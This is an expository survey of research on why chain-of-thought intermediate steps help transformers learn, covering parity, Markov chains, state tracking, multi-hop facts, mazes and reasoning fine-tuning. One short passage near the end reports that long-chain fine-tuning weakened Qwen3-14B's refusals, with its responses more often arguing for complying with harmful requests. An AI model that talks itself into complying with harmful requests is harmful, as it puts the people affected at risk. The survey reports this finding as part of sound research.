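Gradient descent on a linear regression applies the same operation at every step, and each correct step usually brings the estimate closer to the answer. Many reasoning tasks lack one or both of these properties. Theorists have therefore studied chains of thought in other small tasks, where a partial result can look unrelated to the answer or the rule can change from step to step. Only some of the explanations for why intermediate steps help also apply to these tasks.

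### Why the final answer gives no direction in parity

If every bit is either +1 or −1, the parity of a list of bits is their product. The list (−1, +1, −1, −1) contains three minus signs, so its parity is −1. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so knowing three of the four bits doesn't help you guess it.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a harder version, in which only some of the d input bits affect the answer and the model must learn which. The teacher's chain multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one number is left. With four relevant bits, the chain is x₅ = x₁x₂, x₆ = x₃x₄ and x₇ = x₅x₆. For the list above, these values are −1, +1 and −1.

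A learner could look for the relevant bits by comparing each target with products of two input bits. The table shows the average of target times product over all 16 possible inputs. An average of 1 means the product always equals the target, and 0 means it equals the target for half of the inputs.

| Target | Product x₁x₂ | Product x₁x₃ | Product x₃x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
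| Final answer x₇ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other three pairs of bits give zero for every target. So each intermediate target distinguishes one pair from the rest, but the final answer does not.

The same problem affects guesses that involve more bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if they depend on almost the same bits. A model that has found 31 of 32 relevant bits therefore predicts no better than chance, and its loss is no lower than if it had found none.

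Kim and Suzuki use a theorem from 2017 that bounds how much the gradient depends on which bits are relevant. The variance of the gradient across all possible targets is at most the squared size of the model's own gradient, divided by the number of targets. There are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, so the informative part of the gradient is only about a billionth the size of the model's own gradient, and a tiny error in the gradient can hide it completely.

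This bound applies to averages over all inputs. In a finite sample, parities also correlate by chance, so Kim and Suzuki needed a further argument. They proved that a model trained with a polynomial number of gradient queries does essentially no better than guessing zero, even with exponentially many samples. Their proof assumes an adversary can add an exponentially small error to each gradient, which is a harsher condition than ordinary rounding.

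The samples contain enough information to identify the relevant bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find them from about d samples because it combines samples with each other, whereas gradient training only averages over them. The network also has enough computing power, since a shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of bits, as Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*.

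### One update with intermediate parities

Kim and Suzuki's model has one softmax attention layer, whose scores depend only on the positions of the tokens. At each step, the layer averages the tokens it attends to, and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their product. This works because two equal bits average to +1 or −1 and have the product +1, while two different bits average to 0 and have the product −1. The model only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step.

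At the start, the layer attends to all positions equally. Under teacher forcing, the correct earlier results are already in the input, so for every step, including the last, the gradient is largest at the right pair of positions. With on the order of d^(2+ε) samples, for some ε > 0, the gradient at those two positions is of order 1/d², and at all other positions it is smaller by a factor of at least order d^(ε/8). One update with a step size slightly above order d² therefore concentrates attention on the right pairs for all steps of the chain at once. The model can then run on its own outputs, and its error shrinks as d grows.

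The theorem applies when d is very large. For ε = 1 and d = 64, the factor d^(ε/8) is only 1.7, which would hardly separate the right positions from the wrong ones. The proven gap between the two kinds of training is also modest unless the number of samples is exponential, in which case the gap is exponential too. With a polynomial number of samples, above order d^(11+ε), final-answer training needs at least about d^(ε/4) gradient queries, while step supervision needs one.

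Kim and Suzuki's experiments show a clear difference at ordinary sizes. They trained with many small updates on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits, of which 8, 16 or 32 were relevant. The results for 32 relevant bits were as follows.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the loss of guessing zero |
| All steps as targets, model uses its own outputs | Chain improves, but the final answer doesn't |
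| All steps as targets, teacher forcing | Solves the task |
| All steps as targets, own outputs with a check | Solves the task in stages |

The model in the first row also ran its layer 31 times before answering, so it had as many steps as the others, but the extra computation didn't help without intermediate targets. The second row shows that targets alone aren't enough. A later step can't learn which earlier results to combine while those results are still wrong. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by supplying the correct results.

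The check in the last row sets the later outputs to zero until the earlier steps produce useful results. Kim and Suzuki proved that, with this check and some rounding of the weights, log₂ k updates are enough for k relevant bits, because each level of the tree can learn once the level below it works.

For parity, the main assumption is that the teacher already knows which bits are relevant. A step such as x₅ = x₁x₂ shows the model that bits 1 and 2 are relevant, which it would have to discover if trained only on final answers. In linear regression, the teacher computes its steps from the examples in the prompt and doesn't need to know w∗. The model also still learns V from final answers there, whereas in parity the final answer gives no useful gradient for any part of the model.

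### Rare long chains and reinforcement learning

Most solutions in ordinary text don't spell out every step. Tsilivis and colleagues model this with a mixture of training examples. A share p of them contains the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to the parity of all d bits, and the rest contain only the parity. They first train on this mixture with next-token prediction.

The model soon learns to write correct chains in a fraction p of its outputs. In the rest, it gives a short answer that is no better than a coin flip, so a fraction p + (1 − p)/2 of sampled answers are correct. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, it writes chains only if p is above 1/3.

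This threshold follows from the first two tokens. Every chain starts with x₁, and so do half of the short answers by chance. An output that starts with x₁ therefore continues as a chain with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

The probability of continuing after the first token is above one half only if p is above 1/3. At p = 0.25 it is 0.4, so a greedy model stops after one token. In the experiments with 50 bits and p = 0.25, a GPT-2-style transformer still did no better than chance after 12.8 million examples.

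Reinforcement learning can raise the share of outputs that are chains. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and then trains only on the correct ones. This keeps all the correct chains but only half of the guesses, so the share of chains rises from p to 2p/(1 + p), and the odds p/(1 − p) double in every round. The share passes 1/3 after six rounds if it starts at one in a hundred, and after 19 rounds if it starts at one in a million.

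Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a series of linear predictors, with a reward given for a long answer only if every step is correct. In their experiments with transformers, rewarding only the final answer also worked, although one of the three algorithms became unstable with this reward when the outputs were very random. With the other two, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent within a few rounds.

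The chains can't be arbitrarily rare, because the model must learn to write them before reinforcement learning can select them. The pre-training required by the theorem grows polynomially with 1/p, so p may shrink like a power of 1/d but not exponentially. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early, the answers grew longer without becoming reliably correct. In seven-digit multiplication, where 10 per cent of the training examples had chains, the model never learned to write them during pre-training, and reinforcement learning failed.

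A reward for correct answers therefore doesn't solve the gradient problem of parity. The model learns the steps from the few chains in the pre-training data, and the reward only makes it use those steps more often.

### Joining facts that never appear together

Every parity example contains all the bits that determine the answer. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, study the opposite case, in which no training example contains both the question and the answer. Their example is the climate of France's capital. Articles about France name Paris, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few articles about France describe the climate of Paris.

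A chain of three variables is enough to show the effect. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability. B equals A with probability 0.9, and C equals B with probability 0.8. The training data contain pairs (A, B) and pairs (B, C), but never A and C together. We want the probability that C = 1 when A = 1.

A model that predicts C directly has no data on this question. It can only use the overall frequency of C = 1, which is 0.5. A model that goes through B can use what it has learned about both pairs:

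P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

This is the correct value, because A influences C only through B.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps help in chains of any length, even if the model has learned the neighbouring pairs imperfectly. Their training loss includes a term that pulls every prediction toward equal probabilities. If this term pulls the two predictions in our example halfway to 0.5, they become 0.7 and 0.65, and the chained estimate is 0.56, which is still closer to the true value of 0.74 than the direct estimate of 0.5.

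They also trained small transformers on networks of 100 randomly connected variables. Each training example showed only variables that were close together in the network, and some strongly related pairs never appeared in the same example. The models predicted these pairs much better when they first generated intermediate variables, even when they chose the variables themselves. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help.

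Two control conditions show that the benefit of intermediate steps depends on the training data. When the examples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models didn't learn reliable local relations that they could chain together. Intermediate steps brought no substantial gain when the examples showed nearly all variables at once. Direct prediction was almost perfect for pairs that appeared together in the local training data.

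The models learn single relations and combine them only at test time. None of the training examples is a worked solution, so this is not step supervision in the sense used for linear regression. But final-answer training from an empty slot has a similar gap between training and testing, because its data never contain a nonzero estimate.

### When every step follows the same rule

Chains of thought can also reduce the amount of training data needed when the examples contain both question and answer. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analyse this with Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A learner sees several example paths and has to name the most likely final state for each starting state. Without a chain of thought, it sees only where each path starts and ends. With one, it sees every state along the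 way, counts the transitions and follows the most frequent one at each step.

The number of paths needed depends on the margin, the difference in probability between the most likely next state and the second most likely. Halving the margin makes this number about four times as large. If all k steps have the same transition probabilities, each path provides k observations of them, which divides the number of paths needed by about k.

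Suppose a process has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.8 at each step. The margin of one step is 0.6. After five steps, the final state depends only weakly on the starting state, and the margin between the two final states is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. According to the leading terms of the formulas, a learner that sees only the end states needs about 300 times as many paths as one that sees every step. The smaller margin accounts for a factor of about 60, and the other learner's ability to pool the five steps in each path accounts for a factor of 5.

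When every step has its own rule, pooling is impossible and the learner has to identify each rule separately. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee any saving in this case, and two of their examples with two steps and two states show that there may or may not be one.

| | Smallest margin of a single step | Margin from start to end | Better method by margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Direct answer, by a factor of 2 |
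| Example 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | Step by step, by a factor of 2.8 |

The factors are calculated from the margins and leave out how often the paths visit each state. The analysis also assumes that the most likely step at each point leads to the most likely final state. It concerns examples in a prompt, not training, and the learner is a simple counting rule.

Linear regression has a shared rule, because the layer uses the same W at every step. In Takanami and Pehlevan's setting with α > 1, five-step chains therefore require only 0.25 training tasks per dimension. If each step had its own W, each task would provide only one useful estimate for each matrix, and chains of any length would require one task per dimension. This follows from the one-step formula and isn't a published result.

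As in linear regression, the steps must also differ enough from one another, because a path that stays in one state contains no information about the other states.

A shared rule helps only if the model learns it as one rule. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this in more than 200,000 training runs, mostly on sums modulo a fixed number. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and modulus 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. The researchers measured the smallest training set from which a model learned the task. Six-layer transformers trained to predict only the final sum failed on all but the smallest versions of the task.

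They then compared two forms of step supervision. In one, the model wrote the running sums after the whole input, so it could use each sum to compute the next. In the other, it output each sum at the corresponding input number, without access to its earlier outputs. For modulus 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, transformers needed 1,700 examples with the first format and 2 million with the second. Both formats had the same targets, so most of the reduction in examples came from using each sum to compute the next.

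Longer sequences contain more uses of the same rule, but they didn't reduce the number of examples that transformers needed. Training on one length also hardly helped with other lengths, and sometimes made the results worse. Recurrent networks, which update one internal state at every input, did share what they learned across lengths. A standard transformer may therefore not achieve the saving in examples that Wang and colleagues calculate, even though it is possible in principle. The linear layer achieves it automatically because it applies the same matrices at every step.

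### How a model learns to track a state

In the shell game, a ball lies under one of several cups, and a player follows it while someone rearranges the cups. Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) use a task of this kind in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* to calculate how a model learns its steps. The input lists L permutations, or rearrangements, and a starting position. The model must write the position after each permutation, and its last output is the answer.

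Each step requires two abilities. An attention head has to find the next permutation, which is always the same distance back in the text. A second module stores one matrix for each permutation and applies it to the current position. Forner and colleagues train both with teacher forcing and summarise their progress in three numbers:

- a is the share of attention on the correct permutation, which starts at 1/L.
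- c measures how well each stored matrix matches its own permutation.
- u measures how much it overlaps with the other permutations.

With g for the number of different permutations, and leaving out constants and a common factor that shrinks as the predictions improve, the equations are

da/dt ∝ L a(1 − a)(c − u)

dc/dt ∝ a + (1 − a)/g

du/dt ∝ (1 − a)/g

At the start c and u are both zero, so the attention doesn't change. The matrices first learn a crude mixture of all permutations that slightly favours the correct one. Once c exceeds u, the attention begins to shift towards the correct permutation. This makes c grow faster, which improves the attention further. The calculated curves agree closely with averages over 100 training runs.

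V and W in the linear model depend on each other in a similar way. In both models, part of the delay in learning comes from having to coordinate two components, even though every step has its own target.

Forner and colleagues also explain why the final accuracy rises suddenly. If the model gets each step right with probability ρ and there are N positions, their approximation for the probability of a correct last position is

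((N − 1)/N) · ((Nρ − 1)/(N − 1))ᴸ + 1/N

For 10 positions and 20 steps, the formula gives these values.

| Accuracy of one step | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Final-answer accuracy stays near the chance level of 10 per cent through most of the improvement in single-step accuracy, then rises quickly. The measured rise came slightly later than calculated. The model is far simpler than a normal transformer, with fixed token embeddings and a module built for applying permutations. It never trains on final answers alone, so its results can't show how much the intermediate targets help.

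### When the steps cost more than they gain

A permutation never moves two different positions to the same place, so an error in tracking persists unless a second error corrects it. In other tasks, an early error can grow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, weigh the benefit of intermediate steps against the harm from these errors.

They treat a chain as a series of smaller questions. A fixed procedure, the chain rule, writes each question from the original one and the earlier questions and answers. For 7 · 26, the chain is

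1. 7 · 2 = 14
2. 10 · 14 = 140
3. 7 · 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can solve this problem, even if it has never seen a two-digit number in a product of this kind. The chain breaks an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, much as the intermediate variable B does for the relation between A and C.

The expected error of the chain's answer is at most the sum of two parts. The oracle-trajectory risk is the model's error on the last question when all earlier answers are correct. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the error added because the model's own earlier answers lead to a different last question.

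Suppose the model makes a single mistake and computes 7 · 2 as 15. It then gets 10 · 15 = 150 and 150 + 42 = 192. The oracle-trajectory risk is zero, because the model would have added 140 and 42 correctly. The final error of 10 is therefore all trajectory mismatch, and it is ten times the original error because the second step multiplies by ten.

How fast the mismatch can grow depends on how much the model's answer changes when the question changes, and how much the chain rule's output changes when earlier questions and answers change. Let r be the product of these two sensitivities and K the number of steps. In the simplest case, the bound on the mismatch is proportional to 1 + r + r² + … + rᴷ⁻². For ten steps, this sum is about 2 if r = 0.5, 9 if r = 1 and 511 if r = 2. If the model dampens differences but the chain rule amplifies them, the mismatch can grow exponentially even when r is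 below 1.

Intermediate steps are guaranteed to help if the sum of the two risks is smaller than the error of a direct answer. More steps can reduce the oracle-trajectory risk by making the last question easier, but they can also let the mismatch grow. In linear regression, a correct gradient step normally shrinks earlier errors, so long chains are unusually safe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible under these conditions. Without limits on the sensitivities, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, even if the model is almost right on every question. The theory assumes that the chain rule is given and that its steps lead to the correct answer if the model makes no mistakes. It therefore doesn't cover how hard it is to learn which questions to ask.

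### Which explanation each task supports

The results support four explanations, and each task isolates some of them better than others. The last column of the table lists a change that would remove most of the benefit of intermediate steps.

| What the steps provide | Clearest support | When the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Linear regression with one layer | The network is deep enough to do the steps internally |
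| Gradient signal | Parity | The learner can combine samples, as Gaussian elimination does |
| Amount of data | Markov chains with a shared rule, modular sums | Every step has its own rule, or the learner can't pool the steps |
| Coverage | Local data, multiplication | The training data already contain the full question with its answer |

Extra computation is the weakest explanation for why intermediate steps help with parity, since a shallow network can represent the answer and 31 passes without intermediate targets didn't help. It is a stronger explanation for arithmetic, where Kim and Suzuki cite a 2023 proof by Feng and colleagues that transformers of constant size can solve basic tasks with a chain of thought but not by answering directly.

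Steps don't need to share a rule for intermediate targets to provide a gradient signal. Each step in Kim and Suzuki's tree has its own attention weights, so the steps can't pool their data, but training still succeeds only with intermediate targets. The state-tracking model describes how training uses such targets, but it doesn't favour any of the four explanations because it includes no comparison with training on the final answer alone.

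In linear regression, the chain helps in all four ways. It lets a single layer take more than one gradient step, gives W a gradient, provides several equations per task, and supplies nonzero estimates as inputs. The last three effects are hard to separate in this task because the same intermediate estimates produce all three.

All four explanations also assume that the model can produce each step from the text before it. This assumption fails for some tasks that require a search with backtracking. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that training on written-out steps doesn't work for these tasks.

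## What experiments on language models show

Language models have many layers and have usually seen worked solutions in their pre-training text, so the limits of a single linear layer may not apply to them. Experiments can still test the linear model's prediction that a model trained on enough step-by-step data will learn the rule behind the steps and be able to apply it beyond its training problems. A model trained only on final answers should do as well as a single pass allows, but without learning how to use an intermediate result.

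The cleanest experiments train the same network twice on the same problems, once with the intermediate steps as targets and once without. They then test both versions on a type of problem that was not in the training data.

### Combining facts for the first time

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each fact links two entities through a relation, as "capital" links the United States to Washington. A two-hop question joins two facts through a bridge entity that the question doesn't name. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. The held-out test used two-hop questions built only from these facts.

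When trained to predict only the answer, the model learned to answer new questions about the familiar facts after very long training. It never learned to answer the held-out questions, even after millions of training steps. When it was also trained to predict the bridge entity, it was nearly perfect on the familiar facts after about 4,000 steps, and its accuracy on the held-out questions also rose substantially.

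In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on four tasks with a 12-layer transformer. Their held-out questions used entities that appeared in training only in single facts. Both versions had perfect accuracy on questions about familiar entities, so the table shows only the held-out accuracy.

| Task | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
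| Find the highest or lowest of three values | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three entities by a value | 18% | 92% |
| Follow two links | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

The first three rows fit the linear model's prediction. Lack of depth does not explain them, since both networks could answer familiar two-hop questions in one pass. Yao and colleagues traced the computation and found that, without steps, the network identifies the bridge entity around the fifth layer, which leaves only the upper layers to look up the second fact. With steps, the bridge entity becomes part of the text, and the network looks up the second fact in a new pass through all its layers. The same weights therefore do both lookups, as V and W do every step in the linear model, so the network can use a fact it has seen only on its own for either lookup.

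The linear model doesn't cover the result in the last row. The network usually listed the right candidates for each condition, and 93 per cent of its intermediate results were correct, but it couldn't identify the entity that appeared in both lists. Writing the steps in other formats didn't help. A linear layer can't fail in this way because it can represent every gradient step exactly. If a language model lacks a general rule for even one step, the whole chain is useless.

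Even with intermediate steps, harder problems take longer to learn and reach lower accuracy. Pengmei and colleagues fitted a curve to held-out accuracy during training on sorting with steps. With three entities, the curve reached half its final height after 55,000 training steps and levelled off at 91 per cent. With five entities, it took 118,000 training steps to reach half its final height and levelled off at 80 per cent.

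### More steps than in training

The newest comparison is in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Liang, Yuan and Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, to apply a list of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of symbols. They trained it on about 1,660 problems with three operations each, then tested it on longer lists.

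| Operations in the test problem | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 5.1% | 79.3% |

This agrees with the linear model, in which a layer trained on short chains can continue correctly for longer. The agreement is only partial, because the rule Qwen has learned works less well in longer problems. Once the linear layer has recovered gradient descent, its steps are equally accurate in chains of any length. If the same were true of Qwen, and each step succeeded independently, its 99.3 per cent accuracy on problems with three operations would imply 98 per cent on problems with nine. It scored 79.3 per cent, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.5 per cent per step, compared with 0.2 per cent in the short problems.

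Language models also differ from the linear model in how much they learn from isolated steps. Liang and colleagues also trained the model on 5,000 single-operation problems, which contain about as many steps in total as the 1,660 longer ones. This model solved only 22.3 per cent of the nine-step problems. In the linear model, a step contributes the same amount to training whether it stands alone or in a chain, provided it starts from a nonzero estimate. A language model must also learn to pass the result of one step on to the next, and single-operation problems contain no examples of this.

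The model could use an operation in long problems even when the researchers had shown it that operation only in single-step problems and the other operations in chains as well. When "rotate" was the operation left out of the chains, accuracy on nine-step problems was 80 per cent with intermediate steps and 10 per cent without them.

Final-answer training can also fail on problems shorter than some of the training problems. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two problem lengths and tested them on a length in between. For the longest increasing subsequence, they trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested on lists of 10. For counting the ways to cross a set of positions, some of them blocked, they trained on 20 and 40 positions and tested on 30. They also fine-tuned the language model Phi-3.5-mini to recover linear equations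 from data and calculate with them.

| Task | Training lengths: answer only / with steps | New length: answer only / with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 97% / 99.5% | 14% / 75% |
| Path counting | 83% / 100% | 21% / 81% |
| Linear equations | 39% / 100% | 2% / 96% |

The scoring was stricter for the models with steps, because their intermediate results also had to be correct. Adding data improved the answer-only models on the training lengths but hardly on the new length. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that these models take a shortcut by recognising a problem's length and applying a pattern memorised for that length. The linear model can't reproduce this failure because its layer averages over the examples in the prompt, so it can't treat two prompt lengths as separate cases. The linear model correctly predicts that steps help here, but it doesn't explain why final-answer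 training does so badly.

Both studies also found that each step must contain everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues left the remaining operations and the current input out of the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85 to 68 per cent. In a simpler version of the equation task, repeating the relevant values before each calculation raised accuracy on the new problem size from 56 to 95 per cent. The linear model meets this requirement by predicting the full weight vector.

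### Training on wrong steps

If a model learns a rule from its intermediate targets, wrong targets should harm it. Yao and colleagues replaced some of the correct entities in the two-hop task's training chains with random ones, and the harm depended on which entities were wrong. Errors in the final entity had little effect when they affected fewer than 20 per cent of the chains. Errors in both the bridge entity and the final entity did much more damage, even at 5 or 10 per cent. A wrong bridge entity is a wrong target for the first step and also a wrong input for the second.

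In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They trained transformers with 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. One version learned to output only the path. Another learned to first write out the search of A*, a standard algorithm that explores promising cells until it reaches the goal. For a third version, the researchers swapped the searches between mazes, so each maze had its correct path but another maze's search. All three trained on 500,000 mazes without loops.

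| Test mazes | Path only | Correct searches | Swapped searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Long corridors with few branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The advantage of swapped searches was even larger for models trained on mazes with loops, at 89.1 per cent against 56.2 per cent on the same type of maze. None of the searches that the swapped models wrote were valid for the maze they were given.

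In the mazes, training on swapped chains was not clearly worse than training on correct ones, which conflicts with the linear model. In that model, swapping gives each regression prompt the gradient steps of another prompt but keeps its own w∗ as the last target. The labels in the prompt then contain no information about the next step, so the step terms of the loss pull V towards zero. For S = I, k = 10 and η = 0.4, the loss is lowest at v = −0.09 and ω = 0.90. After 11 passes, the estimate from a layer with these values reaches 68 per cent of w∗, compared with more than 99 per cent after training on correct chains. These figures are calculated from the loss and don't come from a published experiment.

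The content of intermediate steps may still matter despite the maze result. A path is itself a sequence of moves, and training supervises each move given the previous ones. The network can also read the whole maze while it writes the path, so it can ignore a useless search. In a held-out two-hop question, however, the model can reach the answer only through the bridge entity. The swapped searches in the maze experiment were also well-formed searches of similar mazes. Training with neutral filler text of the same length would show whether the model benefits from this structure or only from the extra tokens.

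Mixing correct and swapped searches was worse than using either kind alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped searches grew, then rose until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with only correct searches. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Inconsistency could also explain part of the damage in the two-hop task, where only a small share of the chains was wrong.

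Even the models trained on correct searches didn't learn A* in a general form. In one test, models were trained on searches of up to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, their accuracy fell from 68 to 16 per cent, and only about half of the correct paths followed a valid search.

Pengmei and colleagues also saw correct answers after wrong steps, but mainly for a limited period of training. In comparison and sorting tasks, the models first found a shortcut to the answer and only later learned to write steps that agreed with it. This took longer on harder problems. A correct answer early in training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the procedure.

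### Performance that falls and then recovers

The chains in these experiments are short or come from a fixed algorithm, whereas the long chains that developers use for fine-tuning contain false starts, checks and changes of approach. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several base models on 20,480 solutions of this longer kind to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at some other tasks, and worse at following instructions.

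Over eight passes through the training data, performance on several benchmarks outside mathematics first fell and then rose above its starting level, so an evaluation after one pass would have suggested that training on chains doesn't generalise. Answers became much longer and then shorter again, and performance tended to be weakest when they were longest. Early in training, the model often tried one unproductive approach after another.

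Ren and colleagues measured the effect of the long chains by removing them from a copy of the data and keeping only the short solution at the end of each. They also trained a model on long chains from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B after training.

| Benchmark | Before training | Short solutions | Long chains | Countdown chains |
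|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 82.4% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 40.3% | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% |

The short solutions also contain steps, so the comparison measures what the exploration before the solution adds, not what steps add to final answers. The Countdown chains contain hardly any mathematical knowledge, yet they helped more with mathematics than the short solutions did. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned procedures such as backtracking and checking. The linear model has no equivalent of this, because its chains contain no detours and all its tasks share one rule.

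The gains depended on the model and the data. Qwen3-8B improved less, and its programming score was no higher with the long chains than with the short solutions. A 1.7B model improved only marginally or became worse. Human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14B model's programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent. More exploration isn't always better, as *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports better generalisation after removing the chains that branched most often.

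Training on the long chains also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. Afterwards, 67 per cent of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests contained arguments for complying, such as an educational purpose, compared with 31 per cent after training on the short solutions. The habit of looking for ways around obstacles may have carried over to these requests.

In their paper on chain supervision, Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that their theory could explain the fall and recovery. They find that when prompts have fewer examples than dimensions, adding chains to the training data can make long reasoning less stable before making it reliable. However, they calculate this for a layer that fits each data set as well as possible, while Ren and colleagues kept the data fixed and trained for longer. Repeating the same chains would change nothing in the theory, but it helped in the experiment.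 With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 62 per cent on AIME, compared with 48 per cent for one pass over 20,000.

*Through the Valley* (Luo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, matches the theory more closely. Ren and colleagues report that it varied the amount of data instead. Training on a small number of long chains reduced accuracy in mathematics, and adding more chains restored it, especially in larger models. The theory predicts this drop and recovery, although nobody has shown that short contexts cause it in language models.

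### Writing steps without step targets

A model can write intermediate steps even if they were never training targets. Whether training supervises the steps is therefore a separate question from whether the model may write them before it answers.

| Method | Steps are training targets | Model writes steps before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer training | No | No |
| Step supervision | Yes | Yes |
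| Prompting for a chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | No | Yes |

The table describes only the method itself. A pre-trained model has probably already learned from many worked solutions in its training text.

Letting models write out steps can even lower their accuracy. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on inferring a rule from examples in the prompt. Averaged over nine data sets, the models got about 30 per cent of answers right when they answered directly and 25 per cent when they reasoned first. The models often stated the wrong rule. Reasoning also put more text between the examples and the answer, and accuracy generally fell when the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering.

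These tasks resemble in-context regression, where the linear model predicts that a chain of thought helps only if the layer has a suitable W. In this respect, the result is consistent with the linear model. The linear model doesn't account for the harm from irrelevant text, because linear attention gives an example the same score wherever it appears in the prompt. All the language models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

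Reinforcement learning on final answers can also train a model to use intermediate steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained the base model DeepSeek-V3 this way, without giving it worked solutions at this stage. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward depended only on a correct answer and the right format. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition. Its responses became steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

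The DeepSeek-R1-Zero result doesn't contradict the linear model. In that model, final answers give no information about W only when training uses a single pass from an empty slot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero takes its own earlier text as input at every step, and the reward changes the probability of the whole chain. Its closest linear counterpart is the multi-pass layer of Xue and colleagues, where final answers can determine W.

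The linear model leaves out how reinforcement learning finds good chains. R1-Zero's base model already solved some of the problems, so reinforcement learning had successful chains to reward, as in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model already had considerable potential for reasoning. They don't compare R1-Zero with a model that received the same rewards but had to answer without intermediate steps, so the rise in accuracy reflects the combined effect of the rewards and the longer chains.

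Rewarding final answers doesn't keep the intermediate steps correct. When Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their maze models with these rewards, the model trained on correct searches in mazes with loops improved from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81 to 43 per cent. This fits the linear model, since Xue and colleagues' layer can also reach the exact answer after two passes without following gradient descent.

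Direct comparisons between the two kinds of training are still inconclusive. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long chains outperformed reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks when the base model, problems and number of updates were the same. However, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and reinforcement learning's results depend strongly on the reward design. DeepSeek first trained its final model, R1, on several thousand example chains, then put it through further stages of both kinds of training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, about two points more than R1-Zero, and scored 16 points higher in programming and four points lower in science. Because R1 had also trained on other data, these differences don't isolate the effect of supervising the steps.
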